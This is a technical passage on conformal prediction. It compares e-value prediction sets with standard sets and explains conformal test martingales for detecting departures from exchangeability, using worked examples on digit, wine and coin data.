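Balinsky and Balinsky's own experiment looks more favorable to e-values. They trained a small neural network to 98% accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They used 5,000 test images for calibration and 5,000 for evaluation, with the network's loss as the score and ε = 0.05.

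| | E-value set | Standard set |
|---|---|---|
| Largest loss allowed | 1.5002 | 0.0247 |
| Probability the network must give a label | 22% | 97.6% |
| Images with no label | 0 | 238 |
| Images with one label | 4,944 | 4,762 |
| Images with several labels | 56 | 0 |

The standard method's 238 empty sets result from the chosen level, not from a defect in the method. The network is wrong on only 2% of images, so a set that errs 5% of the time must sometimes reject even the network's correct first choice. A user who dislikes empty sets can choose a smaller ε and still have a standard set with a known error rate. The e-value set's actual error rate, by contrast, is below 5% by an amount the user does not control.

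### What the threshold discards

The e-value set is wasteful because it uses only a small part of what validity promises. If the set keeps labels with e-values below a threshold $t$, its error probability is $P(e \ge t)$. For any nonnegative variable, the area under this curve is the expected value, so

$$\int_0^\infty P(e \ge t)\,dt = \mathbb{E}[e] \le 1.$$

The integral of the error probability over all thresholds $t$ is therefore at most 1. Markov's inequality bounds the error probability at each threshold separately by $1/t$, and the integral of $1/t$ is infinite, so the error probabilities cannot equal these bounds at every threshold.

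Suppose the set with threshold 10 errs exactly 10% of the time. Every lower threshold gives a smaller set, which errs at least as often, so the thresholds from 0 to 10 already account for the e-value's maximum expected value of 1. The e-value must then equal 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise be 0. Any e-value that is also positive for weaker evidence, or exceeds 10 for stronger evidence, errs less than 10% of the time at this threshold. Koning and van Meer conclude that e-values play no fundamental role in yes-or-no prediction sets. In their view, the gain comes from reporting the e-values themselves, which exclude each label to its own degree.

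Alami and colleagues found a way to keep the standard set and still have positive e-values. They prove that, among the usual calibrators, which must work for every p-value, essentially only the all-or-nothing one reproduces the standard set at every sample size. But a conformal p-value takes only the values $1/(n+1), 2/(n+1), \dots, 1$, so the expected payoff of an all-or-nothing bet can fall below the allowed maximum of 1. With nine calibration scores and ε = 0.15, the bet pays 1/0.15 = 6.67 when the p-value is 0.1 and nothing otherwise, so its expected payoff is only 0.67. The remaining 0.33 can be spread as small payoffs over the larger p-values without changing which labels the set excludes. The construction fails if $\varepsilon(n+1)$ is a whole number, because nothing is left over. As $n$ grows, the leftover shrinks and the bet approaches all-or-nothing again.

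These e-values are useful for averaging. In ten-fold cross-conformal prediction on a dataset of abalone shells, with a 90% coverage target, averaging them gave intervals with a mean length of 6.7, compared with 10.2 for Shafer's conversion rule. Both methods achieved 90% coverage and have a proven coverage guarantee of 1−ε. To get the shorter intervals, Alami and colleagues drew a random number $U$ between 0 and 1 and excluded a label if its average e-value exceeded $U/\varepsilon$. This is valid, but two analysts with the same data can report different intervals. Koning and van Meer advise against such randomisation unless the prediction set must either include or exclude each label.

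### Coverage in every batch

*E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) proposes three uses of e-values that go beyond the ordinary coverage guarantee. In the first, data arrive in batches, and the user wants a probability of 1−ε that every prediction set in every batch contains the true outcome. The user doesn't need to know the number of batches in advance. For example, a drug might be introduced at one hospital after another, and each hospital would use data from past patients for calibration and predict the outcome for a new patient.

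Standard sets at a fixed level cannot do this. Suppose the batches are independent, the scores have no ties, and batch $t$ has $n_t$ calibration scores with $\varepsilon(n_t+1) \ge 1$. The set then misses with probability

$$\frac{\lfloor\varepsilon(n_t+1)\rfloor}{n_t+1} > \frac{\varepsilon}{2},$$

because rounding down a number that is at least 1 removes less than half of it. The chance of no miss in $T$ batches is therefore below $(1-\varepsilon/2)^T$, which tends to zero. With 99 calibration scores per batch and ε = 0.1, each set misses exactly 10% of the time, and the chance of a clean record falls below one half after seven batches.

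The e-value method reinvests the winnings. Let $M_{t-1}$ be the product of the true labels' e-values in the first $t-1$ batches. In batch $t$, the method keeps every label $y$ for which

$$M_{t-1}\, e_t(y) < \frac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

If each batch is exchangeable conditional on the earlier ones, every factor is a fair bet when it is made. The set in batch $t$ misses exactly when the new product $M_t$ reaches 1/ε. By Ville's inequality, the probability that any set ever misses is at most ε.

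However, the product tends to shrink. Its expected value stays at 1 only because rare runs of large e-values balance many small ones. For exponential scores, the logarithm of an e-value averages about −0.58, so a typical batch multiplies the product by 0.56. As the product falls, the next e-value must be larger to exclude a label. No e-value in batch $t$ can exceed $n_t+1$, so once $M_{t-1}$ is at or below $1/(\varepsilon(n_t+1))$, the set contains every label. With ε = 0.1, this bound is 0.1 for 99 calibration scores and 0.01 for 999. A product shrinking at the typical rate reaches these values after about four and eight batches respectively. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that their sets grow with the number of batches.

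They set aside the simplest alternative, adding up the error probabilities of standard sets, on the mistaken grounds that it requires a known number of batches. The levels can shrink from batch to batch. For instance, levels of $\varepsilon/(t(t+1))$ for batch $t$ add up to ε over infinitely many batches. The next table compares the two methods for exponential scores with mean 1, 999 calibration scores per batch and ε = 0.1, assuming that the running product shrinks at its typical rate.

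| Batch | Cut-off of the e-value set | Cut-off of the standard set at shrinking levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 33 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 111 | 6.0 |
| 9 | None | 7.5 |
| 10 | None | None |

Here the standard sets are much smaller and last slightly longer. Both methods would last longer if later batches were larger. A large e-value raises the product and tightens the next set, so the e-value method then does better, but one cannot count on getting a large e-value under exchangeability.

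In one response, Gauthier and colleagues raise the scores to the power 1/4. This brings the e-values closer together, and for exponential scores the product then loses only about 4.5% per batch. However, a label in the first batch of the table must then have a score about 7,000 times the average before the set excludes it. A very confident classifier can meet this requirement. If 99 calibration losses are 0.0001 each and a wrong label has a loss of 16, the fourth roots are 0.1 and 2, and the wrong label still gets an e-value of 17.

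They also suggest staking only a fraction of the capital on each batch and keeping the rest, but did not test this. The trade-off is the same. With a fraction of one tenth, the product hardly shrinks, but the first set excludes a label only if its e-value is at least 91 instead of 10.

Other methods address a single growing dataset. Scharfstein and Kuchibhotla (2026), in *Time-uniform conformal and PAC prediction*, consider an analyst who updates a prediction set after every observation and stops whenever they like, perhaps when the set looks precise enough. For IID data, they prove that the final set has coverage 1−ε under every stopping rule exactly when the lowest coverage over all times averages at least 1−ε. In 100 simulated streams of 100,000 normal observations, the lowest coverage of split conformal sets averaged 83.8% at a 90% target. The lowest coverage of their own sets, which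 use a more cautious quantile of the calibration scores and no e-values, averaged 89.0%. This guarantee applies to one future observation after the analyst stops, so it is weaker than a guarantee of never missing in any batch.

*COINS* (2026) deals with a single outcome that the user predicts in several stages from a shared calibration sample and can stop predicting at any stage. Its procedure excludes labels one stage at a time. The resulting counts also define an e-process, a nonnegative process whose expected value is at most 1 whenever the user stops. Keeping the labels for which this process is below 1/ε gives exactly the original sets, so using e-values here does not make the sets larger.

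### Error levels read off the data

The second use of e-values is to choose the error level after seeing the data. A doctor may have time to consider only two diagnoses, however uncertain the case. Suppose four diseases have e-values of 0.2, 0.9, 25 and 40. A set containing the first two excludes diseases with e-values of at least 25, so the doctor can report it with an error level of 1/25, or 4%. If the third e-value had been 3, the error level would have been 1/3, or about 33%.

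Let $\tilde\varepsilon$ be the chosen level, which may depend on the data in any way. A miss at this level means that the true label's e-value $e$ is at least $1/\tilde\varepsilon$. The variable that equals $1/\tilde\varepsilon$ when the set misses and 0 otherwise can therefore never exceed $e$, and so

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}\{\text{miss}\}}{\tilde\varepsilon}\right] \le \mathbb{E}[e] \le 1.$$

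This guarantee is ordinary coverage when the level is fixed in advance. If the level varies with the data, the ratio of the actual error rate to the stated one is at most 1 on average, but it may be far above 1 for some levels.

Suppose that one parcel in ten has an odd shape, and that the true weight's e-value is always 10 for odd parcels and 0 for the rest. These e-values are valid because they average 1. The depot states an error level of 10% for odd parcels and 0.1% for the others. Every prediction set for an odd parcel then misses the true weight, despite the stated level of 10%. The overall error rate is 10%, but the stated levels average only 1.1%.

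Coverage is thus not always at least one minus the average level. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *Backward Conformal Prediction*, derive that inequality as a first-order approximation, which is good when the level varies little from case to case. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error rate is at most the square root of the average level. In the parcel example, this bound is 10.4%, so it cannot be improved much.

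*Backward Conformal Prediction* also shows how to estimate the average level before trusting the sets. The method treats each calibration example in turn as the new one, finds the level that the size rule would have required, and averages these levels. The paper proves that the estimation error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ for IID data, bounded scores and a fixed set size, under some further conditions. The size rule can also depend on the case, for example allowing more diagnoses for patients with unusual symptoms. *Adaptive Coverage Policies in Conformal Prediction* uses the same guarantee to choose levels from the data.

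E-values give a guarantee, which standard sets did not, to the dispatcher who picked between an 80% and a 90% interval after seeing both, but it holds only on average over the levels. Nine calibration errors are also too few to make the intervals useful.

### Labels on which experts disagree

Conformal prediction usually assumes that each calibration example has one correct label, but experts can disagree. Shown a photograph of a rash, seven dermatologists might say eczema and three psoriasis. One solution is to draw a label at random for each calibration photograph, in proportion to the experts' votes, and to treat the new photograph's label as drawn the same way. The data are then exchangeable and ordinary conformal prediction applies, but the prediction set depends on which labels were drawn.

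Repeating the draw and averaging makes the result more stable. As in cross-conformal prediction, keeping labels whose average p-value is above ε guarantees coverage of only 1−2ε. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* obtains 1−ε by keeping labels whose average e-value is below 1/ε.

This comparison favours e-values only if both methods use the same nominal ε. Keeping the labels whose average p-value is above ε/2 restores the full guarantee. If the experts mostly agree, so that every draw gives similar results, the resulting set is often smaller than the e-value set. For exponential scores, with ε = 0.05 and many calibration examples, the cut-off is about 3.7 for p-values at the halved level and about 20 for e-values.

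Better e-values can reverse the result. Alami and colleagues combined the predictions of seven models on four datasets, with a 95% coverage target. Averaging p-values at the halved level gave mean set sizes of 3.9, 3.3, 3.0 and 6.9. A weighted average of their set-preserving e-values gave 2.9, 1.7, 1.7 and 5.1, and coverage stayed at 95% or above. Some of this improvement may come from the weights, which they tuned on separate data to make the sets small. A competing method that intersects standard sets at tuned levels did about equally well. Koning and van Meer point out that this method is equivalent to averaging all-or-nothing e-values and rounding the result to a yes-or-no set.

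## Conformal test martingales: betting against exchangeability as data arrive

The bets so far have assumed exchangeability and used it to exclude labels, but the same tools can test exchangeability itself. If the data are exchangeable, the smoothed p-values of the true labels are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. A gambler can bet against this, one p-value at a time, and large winnings are evidence that the order of the data matters. The gambler's capital is a conformal test martingale, an idea that Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman introduced in 2003.

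### The betting loop

The gambler starts with a capital of $S_0 = 1$. Each bet is a betting function, a nonnegative function on the interval from 0 to 1 with an area of exactly 1 under it. The gambler chooses $f_n$ before the $n$th observation arrives, and the loop then runs as follows:

1. Score the new observation and all the earlier ones.
2. Compute its smoothed p-value $p_n$, using a random number $\theta_n$ to break ties.
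3. Multiply the capital by $f_n(p_n)$.
4. Choose the next betting function, using the p-values seen so far.

Rescoring every observation at each step is slow if it means retraining a model. In *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection*, Volkhonskiy, Burnaev and colleagues (2017) avoid this by computing every score from one fixed training set, so each new observation needs only one new score.

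The game is fair if the data are exchangeable. Since $p_n$ is uniform and independent of the earlier p-values, the expected capital after the next bet is

$$\mathbb{E}[S_n \mid p_1, \dots, p_{n-1}] = S_{n-1}\int_0^1 f_n(p)\,dp = S_{n-1}.$$

Independence matters because the gambler used the earlier p-values to choose $f_n$. The bet is fair to a gambler who has seen those p-values but not the observations behind them. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the capital ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. This bound holds for any score and any betting functions, but if they are poorly chosen, the capital may not grow when exchangeability fails.

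Without the random $\theta_n$, the p-values would be slightly too large, and a gambler who bets on small ones would lose a little on average.

### Four parcels by hand

Suppose the parcel depot has just replaced its camera, and the model's errors on the next four parcels are 1.4, 0.5, 1.8 and 2.4 kg. The nine calibration errors count as the first nine observations, but the gambler did not bet on them. The table follows two gamblers. One uses the calibrator $\frac{1}{2}p^{-1/2}$, which is also a betting function because the area under it is 1. The other uses a two-step bet from Volkhonskiy and colleagues, which pays 1.5 if the p-value is below 0.5 and 0.5 otherwise.

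| Parcel | Error (kg) | Larger errors so far | θ | p-value | Capital, calibrator | Capital, two-step bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 1.29 | 1.50 |
| 11 | 0.5 | 6 | 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 12 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 1.35 | 1.13 |
| 13 | 2.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 3.14 | 1.69 |

For parcel 12, one earlier error is larger and the new error ties only with itself, so the p-value is (1 + 0.2)/12 = 0.10. The calibrator multiplies the capital by $0.5/\sqrt{0.10} = 1.58$, raising it from 0.85 to 1.35. The two-step bet pays the same for a p-value of 0.05 as for 0.49, so it gains less from parcel 13. Neither gambler has much evidence yet, since even a capital of 3.14 is "not worth more than a bare mention" on Jeffreys's scale.

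### Choosing a betting function

The gambler has to guess how the p-values will depart from uniformity. If new observations look strange, their p-values will be small, and the natural choice is the power bet, which is the calibrator $\kappa p^{\kappa-1}$ again. A smaller κ is a bolder bet. At a p-value of 0.01, the bet multiplies the gambler's capital by 6.3 with κ = 0.1 and by 5.0 with κ = 0.5, but at a p-value of 0.5 the multipliers are only 0.19 and 0.71.

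A gambler who does not know which κ to use can divide the initial capital among all of them and let each share grow separately. The total is then

$$S_n = \int_0^1 \prod_{i=1}^n \kappa p_i^{\kappa-1}\,d\kappa,$$

which Vovk calls the simple mixture. Over time, most of the money ends up with the values of κ that have done best. Volkhonskiy and colleagues use a cruder mixture that averages the payoffs anew at every step, as if the gambler redistributed the capital equally after each observation.

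The best κ may change over time, so the gambler can average over randomly changing sequences of κ instead of constant ones. Some capital is then always moving to other values. Some sequences can also include pauses, during which their share of the capital stays in cash. The average is fair because each sequence alone is a fair strategy.

All these strategies lose if the p-values are too large. Valentina Fedorova, Nouretdinov and colleagues pointed out that one can bet against any departure from uniformity. If the gambler knew the density of the next p-value, Kelly's rule would recommend that density as the betting function. A histogram of past p-values gives an estimate of it. With $B$ equal bins, $C$ dummy p-values in each bin at the start, and $m_i$ of the $m$ real p-values so far in bin $i$, the bet pays

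$$\frac{C + m_i}{C + m/B}$$

if the next p-value falls in bin $i$. With $B = C = 10$, suppose 20 of the first 100 p-values were above 0.9. The bet then pays 30/20 = 1.5 for another one. The dummy values prevent the gambler from staking too much on a few early p-values.

The Simple Jumper is easier still to compute. In the version of Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, it has three accounts that each start with a third of the money and use the betting functions

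$$f_\epsilon(p) = 1 + \epsilon(p - 0.5), \qquad \epsilon \in \{-1, 0, 1\}.$$

One account bets on small p-values, one bets on large p-values, and one does not bet. Before each observation, the gambler takes a fraction $J$ of every account, typically 1%, and divides the total equally among the three. This leaves some money in each account in case the direction of the departure from exchangeability changes.

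If the first p-value is 0.1, the account betting on small p-values holds 0.47, the account that doesn't bet holds 0.33, and the account betting on large p-values holds 0.20. The total is still 1 because the opposite bets cancel. If the second p-value is also 0.1, the total rises to 1.11 because more of the money is now on small p-values. No single observation can multiply the capital by more than 1.5, so the Simple Jumper needs at least 12 observations to reach 100.

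The Simple Jumper can also miss a change altogether. Suppose the depot's new camera makes larger errors in both directions, and the score is the signed error, the true weight minus the estimate. The new p-values then cluster near 0 and near 1, and the bets on small and large values roughly cancel. *Betting on Moments* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) replaces the straight line in the betting function with Legendre polynomials of increasing degree, each with zero net area between 0 and 1. The first, $2p - 1$, gives the Simple Jumper again, and the second is $6p^2 - 6p + 1$. The betting function $1 + \frac{1}{2}(6p^2 - 6p + 1)$ multiplies the capital by about 1.36 for a p-value of 0.05 or 0.95 and by 0.75 for a p-value of 0.5. On simulated p-values that cluster at both ends but average 0.5, the original jumper lost money while the degree-2 version's capital grew exponentially.

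A gambler can bet on several degrees at once by multiplying their betting functions (and, for three or more degrees, dividing by a constant so that the area under the product is 1). However, the number of accounts grows exponentially with the number of degrees. With five possible stakes per degree, three degrees need 125 accounts and four need 625, and the gambler has to divide the money that moves before each observation among all of them. Hallberg Szabadváry's "variational" version runs a separate jumper for each degree and multiplies bets based on each jumper's average stake, so three degrees need only 15 accounts.

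### Handwritten digits and absences from work

Vovk tested the method on the 9,298 handwritten digits of the US Postal Service dataset, in their original order. The score of each image was its distance to the nearest image with the same label, divided by its distance to the nearest image with a different label. A strategy with changing κ and pauses turned an initial capital of 1 into 4.71 × 10¹⁸, while the simple mixture reached 2.18 × 10¹⁰. When Vovk shuffled the digits, which makes them exchangeable, the first strategy finished with 0.0142.

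A conventional test on the same scores, applied to the whole dataset at once, gives a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹, which is also overwhelming evidence but is available only after the last digit. The martingale shows when the evidence builds up, and Vovk judged that by about the 2,400th digit retraining a classifier would have been definitely desirable.

The second dataset contains 740 absences from work at a courier company in Brazil between 2007 and 2010. Vovk used the employees' age, education and number of children as features, and disciplinary failure (yes or no) as the label. The p-values tended to be too large, meaning that new records looked less strange than expected under exchangeability. A power bet would have lost money on these p-values, but the histogram bet with ten bins finished with 100.50, compared with 0.00841 after shuffling.

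This evidence is much weaker than that from the digits. The capital barely passed 100, and it began to show a departure only after about the 650th record. With other settings (20 bins, two more attributes and a different score), the final capital was 3,447, but the departure took about as long to detect. The 1% guarantee also applies only to a strategy fixed before seeing the data, and Vovk was choosing attributes and settings for an existing dataset.

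### Red wine after white

Vovk, Petej and colleagues asked whether such a martingale could be used to decide when to retrain a predictor. They used a dataset of 4,898 white and 1,599 red wines, each with chemical measurements and a quality score. They set aside 1,599 white wines for testing and divided the other 3,299 into three folds for training. For each fold, they trained a model on the other two and ran the Simple Jumper, first over the wines in that fold and then over the test wines. The test wines were either the white wines set aside or all the red ones.

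With a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and the signed error as the score, all three martingales fell on white wine. On red wine they began to rise steeply soon after the change and reached about 10⁷⁰. If the user retrains as soon as any of the three reaches 100, the chance of ever retraining needlessly is at most 3%.

To compare scores, the researchers trained on 1,000 white wines, ran the martingale over another 1,000, and then switched to red. They repeated this 1,000 times and recorded how many red wines passed before the capital reached 100. The table gives the medians.

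| Prediction method | Signed error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 55 | 88 |
| Random forest | 70 | 222 |
| Nearest neighbour | 92 | 192 |
| Support vector regression | 156 | 720 |

Using the signed error gave a faster alarm for every method, probably because the models' mistakes on red wine tended to be in one direction, which the absolute error does not show. The neural network lost the most accuracy on red wine and also gave the fastest alarm, which is convenient because a user most needs the warning when predictions get much worse.

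An even faster score, with a median delay of 29 wines, ignored quality and measured only how far a wine's chemistry was from that of the nearest training wine. But it would also raise an alarm if the new wines were chemically different and the model still predicted their quality well, in which case there may be no need to retrain.

Hallberg Szabadváry ran the Legendre jumpers on the same wines, treating quality as a class label and using a nearest-neighbour score. The first 1,599 wines served as initial data, and the martingales bet on the other 4,898. The next table shows the final capital for four orderings of the dataset.

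| Order of the wines | Simple Jumper | Variational jumper, degrees 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 10⁻⁸·⁴ | 10⁻¹⁹·¹ |
| Red, then white | 10³⁹·⁴ | 10⁴⁹·³ |
| White, then red | 10³²·⁴ | 10³⁸·³ |
| Original file order | 10⁵⁶·² | 10⁸⁸·⁹ |

Red wines also come before white ones in the original file, so the extra evidence there must come from the order of the wines within each colour, which the second ordering destroys. Bets of degree 2 alone reached only 10¹⁰·⁴ on red followed by white, so most of the evidence came from the average p-value, and the higher degrees added to it.

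The higher degrees also lose more money when nothing has changed, as happened with the shuffled data. Hallberg Szabadváry reduces this loss by averaging martingales with five values of $J$ from 0.0001 to 1. At $J = 1$ the accounts become equal again before every observation, so opposite bets cancel and that fifth of the money never changes. The total therefore cannot fall below 0.2. In the original file order, the averaged variational jumper reached about 10¹⁰⁰.

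Higher degrees helped only modestly in deciding when to retrain. In a random-forest experiment like that of Vovk, Petej and colleagues, the median delay before capital reached 100 fell from 86 wines to 83, and the delay before it reached a million fell from 165 to 141. The forest's average error was 0.49 on white wine and 0.81 on red, so each wine of delay means one more unreliable prediction. All these comparisons use one dataset with an abrupt change, and the results could differ for gradual changes.

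When nothing changes, the gambler keeps losing capital. Vovk, Petej and colleagues simulated the Simple Jumper on a million uniform p-values and found a median final capital of about 10⁻¹⁷²⁰, although the expected value is exactly 1. After 1,000 observations without a change, a typical gambler has about 0.02 left and must recover that loss before a later change can bring the capital to 100. Alarm rules for long-running monitors therefore measure growth since some recent low point.

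### Betting on a suspected change

A user who suspects a particular change can design the bet for it. In *Validity and efficiency of the conformal CUSUM procedure*, Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman (2024) start with a guess $Q_0$ for the distribution before the change and a guess $Q_1$ for the distribution after it, and use the likelihood ratio $L = Q_1/Q_0$ as the score. The betting function $f(p)$ is the value that $L$ exceeds with probability $p$ under $Q_0$, so each bet multiplies the capital by roughly the likelihood ratio of the observation.

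Suppose we suspect that a fair coin will start to land heads with probability 0.6. The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 for heads and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for tails, so the bet pays 1.2 if the p-value is at most 0.5 and 0.8 otherwise. After the change, the capital of a gambler with a long record of fair tosses grows at a long-run average rate of about 2% per toss, and takes about 230 tosses to multiply by 100. The growth eventually slows because later tosses are compared with a record that includes the new ones.

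The guesses affect only how quickly the gambler profits from a change. For IID data from any distribution, even one unlike $Q_0$, the p-values are uniform, so the capital behaves exactly as the running product of likelihood ratios would if the data came from $Q_0$. The user can therefore work out how often false alarms occur once, by theory or simulation, without knowing the true distribution.

No betting function, however, can make up for a poorly chosen score. Suppose the depot's model used to overestimate and underestimate weights equally often, and now underestimates every weight by the same range of amounts as before. The absolute errors have the same distribution as before, so their p-values stay independent and uniform. A gambler who sees only those p-values cannot profit from the change, but one who uses signed errors can.

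A better predictive model would not remove the problem. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) proves that undetectable changes exist even when the score comes from the true conditional density of the labels before the change, which is ideal for prediction. The depot is a simple example if its errors followed a bell curve centred on zero before the change, because that density ranks weights exactly as the absolute error does. Scores based on the likelihood ratio between the distributions before and after the change avoid the problem, but they require guessing what will change.

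### Why not multiply conformal e-values?

The product of successive conformal e-values is not a martingale, even though each e-value is the payoff of a bet. In Vovk's coin example, which normalises scores of 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the next e-value has an expected value above 1 if heads have been rare and below 1 if they have been common. To get a martingale, the gambler uses p-values instead, which is less simple because it requires random numbers and a betting function.

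Three tosses are enough to exploit this. (If all the tosses so far are tails, every e-value is 1.)

| First two tosses | Product after two tosses | Expected product after three |
|---|---|---|
| Tails, tails | 1 | 2 |
| Tails, heads | 2 | 1.5 |
| Heads, tails | 0 | 0 |
| Heads, heads | 1 | 0.5 |

The four rows are equally likely and each column averages 1, so the game is fair for a gambler who always stops after two tosses, or always after three. But a gambler who continues only after two tails finishes with an average of (2 + 2 + 0 + 1)/4 = 1.25. The product is therefore not valid evidence for someone who can stop at will.

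*Conformal e-testing* (Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman, 2020) shows that Ville's inequality can fail almost completely for the product. Suppose the scores are the same, but heads has a probability of only 1 in 10,000. The product stays at 1 until the first heads, and if that comes on toss $n$, the product jumps to $n$. The first 99 tosses are all tails with probability 0.9999⁹⁹, or about 99%, and heads will eventually appear, so the product reaches 100 at some point with about that probability, even though the tosses are IID. For a test martingale, this probability would be at most 1%. The next tails, which almost always comes on the following toss, reduces the product to zero.

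The product is still a valid e-value if the user fixes the number of observations $N$ in advance. To prove this, we work backwards in time. Let $\mathcal{F}_{n+1}$ stand for knowledge of the unordered bag of the first $n$ observations and of every later observation in order. The bets are fair in reverse, so $\mathbb{E}[e_n \mid \mathcal{F}_{n+1}] \le 1$. Suppose we have already shown that the product of the first $n-1$ e-values has an expected value of at most 1 given $\mathcal{F}_n$. Since $\mathcal{F}_n$ includes the $n$th observation and the bag before it, it determines $e_n$, and so

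$$\mathbb{E}[e_1 \cdots e_n \mid \mathcal{F}_{n+1}] = \mathbb{E}\big[e_n\,\mathbb{E}[e_1 \cdots e_{n-1} \mid \mathcal{F}_n] \,\big|\, \mathcal{F}_{n+1}\big] \le \mathbb{E}[e_n \mid \mathcal{F}_{n+1}] \le 1.$$

Repeating the step up to $n = N$ proves the claim. An auditor can therefore multiply the e-values from a complete log of 10,000 records and report the result, but cannot watch the product grow, stop at a high point, and report that value.

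Continuous monitoring is still possible with a weaker guarantee. *Conformal e-prediction for change detection* (Vovk, 2020) considers a monitor that raises an alarm when the product of the e-values since the last alarm reaches a threshold $c$, then restarts the product. If the data are IID, at most about one observation in $c$ triggers an alarm in the long run. The proof again reverses time, because the e-values do give a martingale in reverse order. A standard alarm rule applied to this martingale raises at least one alarm in every interval between the forward alarms, so the known limit on the standard rule's false alarms also applies to the forward ones. This limits the frequency of false alarms over a long period, but it does not make an early one unlikely.

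In simulations, the product of e-values has detected changes well. Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman normalised the likelihood ratios to obtain e-values and compared their product with Simple Jumper martingales. When the data changed after 1,000 observations, the product grew much faster at first. But the e-values used guesses about the change, while the Simple Jumper is a general-purpose bet. When Vovk and colleagues later gave the martingale a betting function based on the same guesses, it and the product were almost indistinguishable once the coin's probability of heads changed from 0.5 to 0.6.

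They also compared the two methods when no change occurred. Both methods were testing for a change in the probability of heads from 0.1 to 0.9, but the probability stayed at 0.1 in all 10,000 simulations of 100 tosses. The martingale's final capital had the distribution that the theory predicts, while the product's distribution was visibly different. Users of the martingale can therefore calculate their false-alarm rates in advance, but no comparable result is known for the product.

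## The upper probability that conformal betting defines

In the betting game, an event's upper probability is the smallest starting capital that guarantees a gambler at least 1 if the event happens. If the gambler may use only conformal test martingales, this amount is the event's conformal upper probability.

Conformal testing is therefore a theory of imprecise probability. In *Testing randomness*, Vovk compares its upper probabilities with those from the IID and exchangeability assumptions for binary sequences of fixed length $N$.

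### Three upper probabilities

Let $E$ be a set of binary sequences of length $N$. Its three upper probabilities are:

- $P_{\text{iid}}(E)$, the largest probability of $E$ when the digits are independent tosses of one coin, over all possible biases of the coin;
- $P_{\text{exch}}(E)$, the largest probability of $E$ under any exchangeable distribution;
- $P_{\text{conf}}(E)$, the smallest starting capital from which some conformal test martingale (scaled to start there instead of at 1) finishes with at least 1 on every sequence in $E$, whatever the random numbers that break ties (apart from cases of probability zero).

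A coin with bias $p$ produces the sequence 01 in two tosses with probability $p(1-p)$, which is at most 1/4, so the upper IID probability of 01 is 1/4. Its upper exchangeability probability is 1/2, because 01 and 10 must be equally likely. Its conformal upper probability is also 1/2.

Vovk proves that for every event,

$$P_{\text{iid}}(E) \le P_{\text{exch}}(E) \le 1.5\sqrt{N}\,P_{\text{iid}}(E),$$

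$$P_{\text{exch}}(E) \le P_{\text{conf}}(E) \le N\,P_{\text{exch}}(E).$$

The left-hand inequalities are simple to prove. Every IID distribution is exchangeable, so allowing all exchangeable distributions cannot lower the maximum. A conformal martingale is fair under every exchangeable distribution, so its expected final capital equals its starting capital. If it always finishes with at least 1 when $E$ happens, its starting capital must be at least the probability of $E$ under each of these distributions.

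The factor $1.5\sqrt N$ comes from comparing exchangeable distributions with coin tosses. Every exchangeable distribution on binary sequences amounts to choosing the number of 1s by any rule and then shuffling. $E$ is most likely when the chosen number is the $k$ for which $E$ contains the largest share of the sequences with $k$ 1s, and that share is $P_{\text{exch}}(E)$. A coin with bias $k/N$ also makes all the sequences with $k$ 1s equally likely, but it produces exactly $k$ 1s only some of the time. The probability that it does is lowest when $k$ is half of $N$, and by Stirling's formula it is never below $1/(1.5\sqrt N)$.

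For 1,000 binary digits, the exact factor is 1/0.0252, or about 40, while $1.5\sqrt N$ is about 47. The factor grows quickly if each observation can take more than two values. A later formula of Vovk's gives a factor of about 10¹² for 1,000 observations with ten possible values each, and about 10⁴³² if there are at least as many possible values as observations.

### Betting everything on one sequence

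Proving the remaining inequality, $P_{\text{conf}}(E) \le N\,P_{\text{exch}}(E)$, requires a betting strategy. Vovk starts with an event that contains a single sequence. Each digit is its own score, so a 1 counts as stranger than a 0. If the first $n$ digits include $k_n$ 1s, the $n$th p-value lies between 0 and $k_n/n$ when the $n$th digit is 1, and between $k_n/n$ and 1 when it is 0.

At every step, the gambler stakes the whole capital on the chosen sequence. If the sequence's $n$th digit is 1, the bet pays $n/k_n$ for a p-value up to $k_n/n$ and nothing otherwise, where $k_n$ is now the number of 1s among the sequence's first $n$ digits. The area under this betting function is 1, so the bet is fair. If the $n$th digit is 0, the gambler makes the corresponding bet on large p-values. For the sequence 0110, a starting capital of 1/6 grows as follows.

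| Step | Digit | Share of digits so far with this value | Bet pays | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 of 1 | 1 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 of 2 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 of 3 | 1.5 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 of 4 | 2 | 1 |

In general, the numerators of the payoffs multiply to $N!$ and the denominators to $k!(N-k)!$, where $k$ is the number of 1s in the whole sequence. The gambler's capital therefore grows by a factor of $\binom{N}{k}$, the number of sequences with $k$ 1s. No exchangeable distribution gives the chosen sequence a probability above $1/\binom{N}{k}$, so for single sequences the conformal and exchangeability upper probabilities are equal.

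For a larger event, the gambler opens an account for each sequence in $E$, with just enough money to reach 1 if that sequence occurs. For each $k$, the total cost of the accounts for sequences with $k$ 1s equals the fraction of all such sequences that belong to $E$, which is at most $P_{\text{exch}}(E)$. If $E$ does not contain the sequence of all 0s, $k$ takes at most $N$ values, so the total cost is at most $N\,P_{\text{exch}}(E)$. If it does, $P_{\text{exch}}(E)$ is 1 and there is nothing to prove.

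The loss of the factor $N$ comes from not knowing how many 1s there will be. If all the sequences in $E$ have the same number of 1s, there is no loss.

### One chance in a million

Together, the two inequalities give

$$P_{\text{conf}}(E) \le 1.5\,N^{1.5}\,P_{\text{iid}}(E).$$

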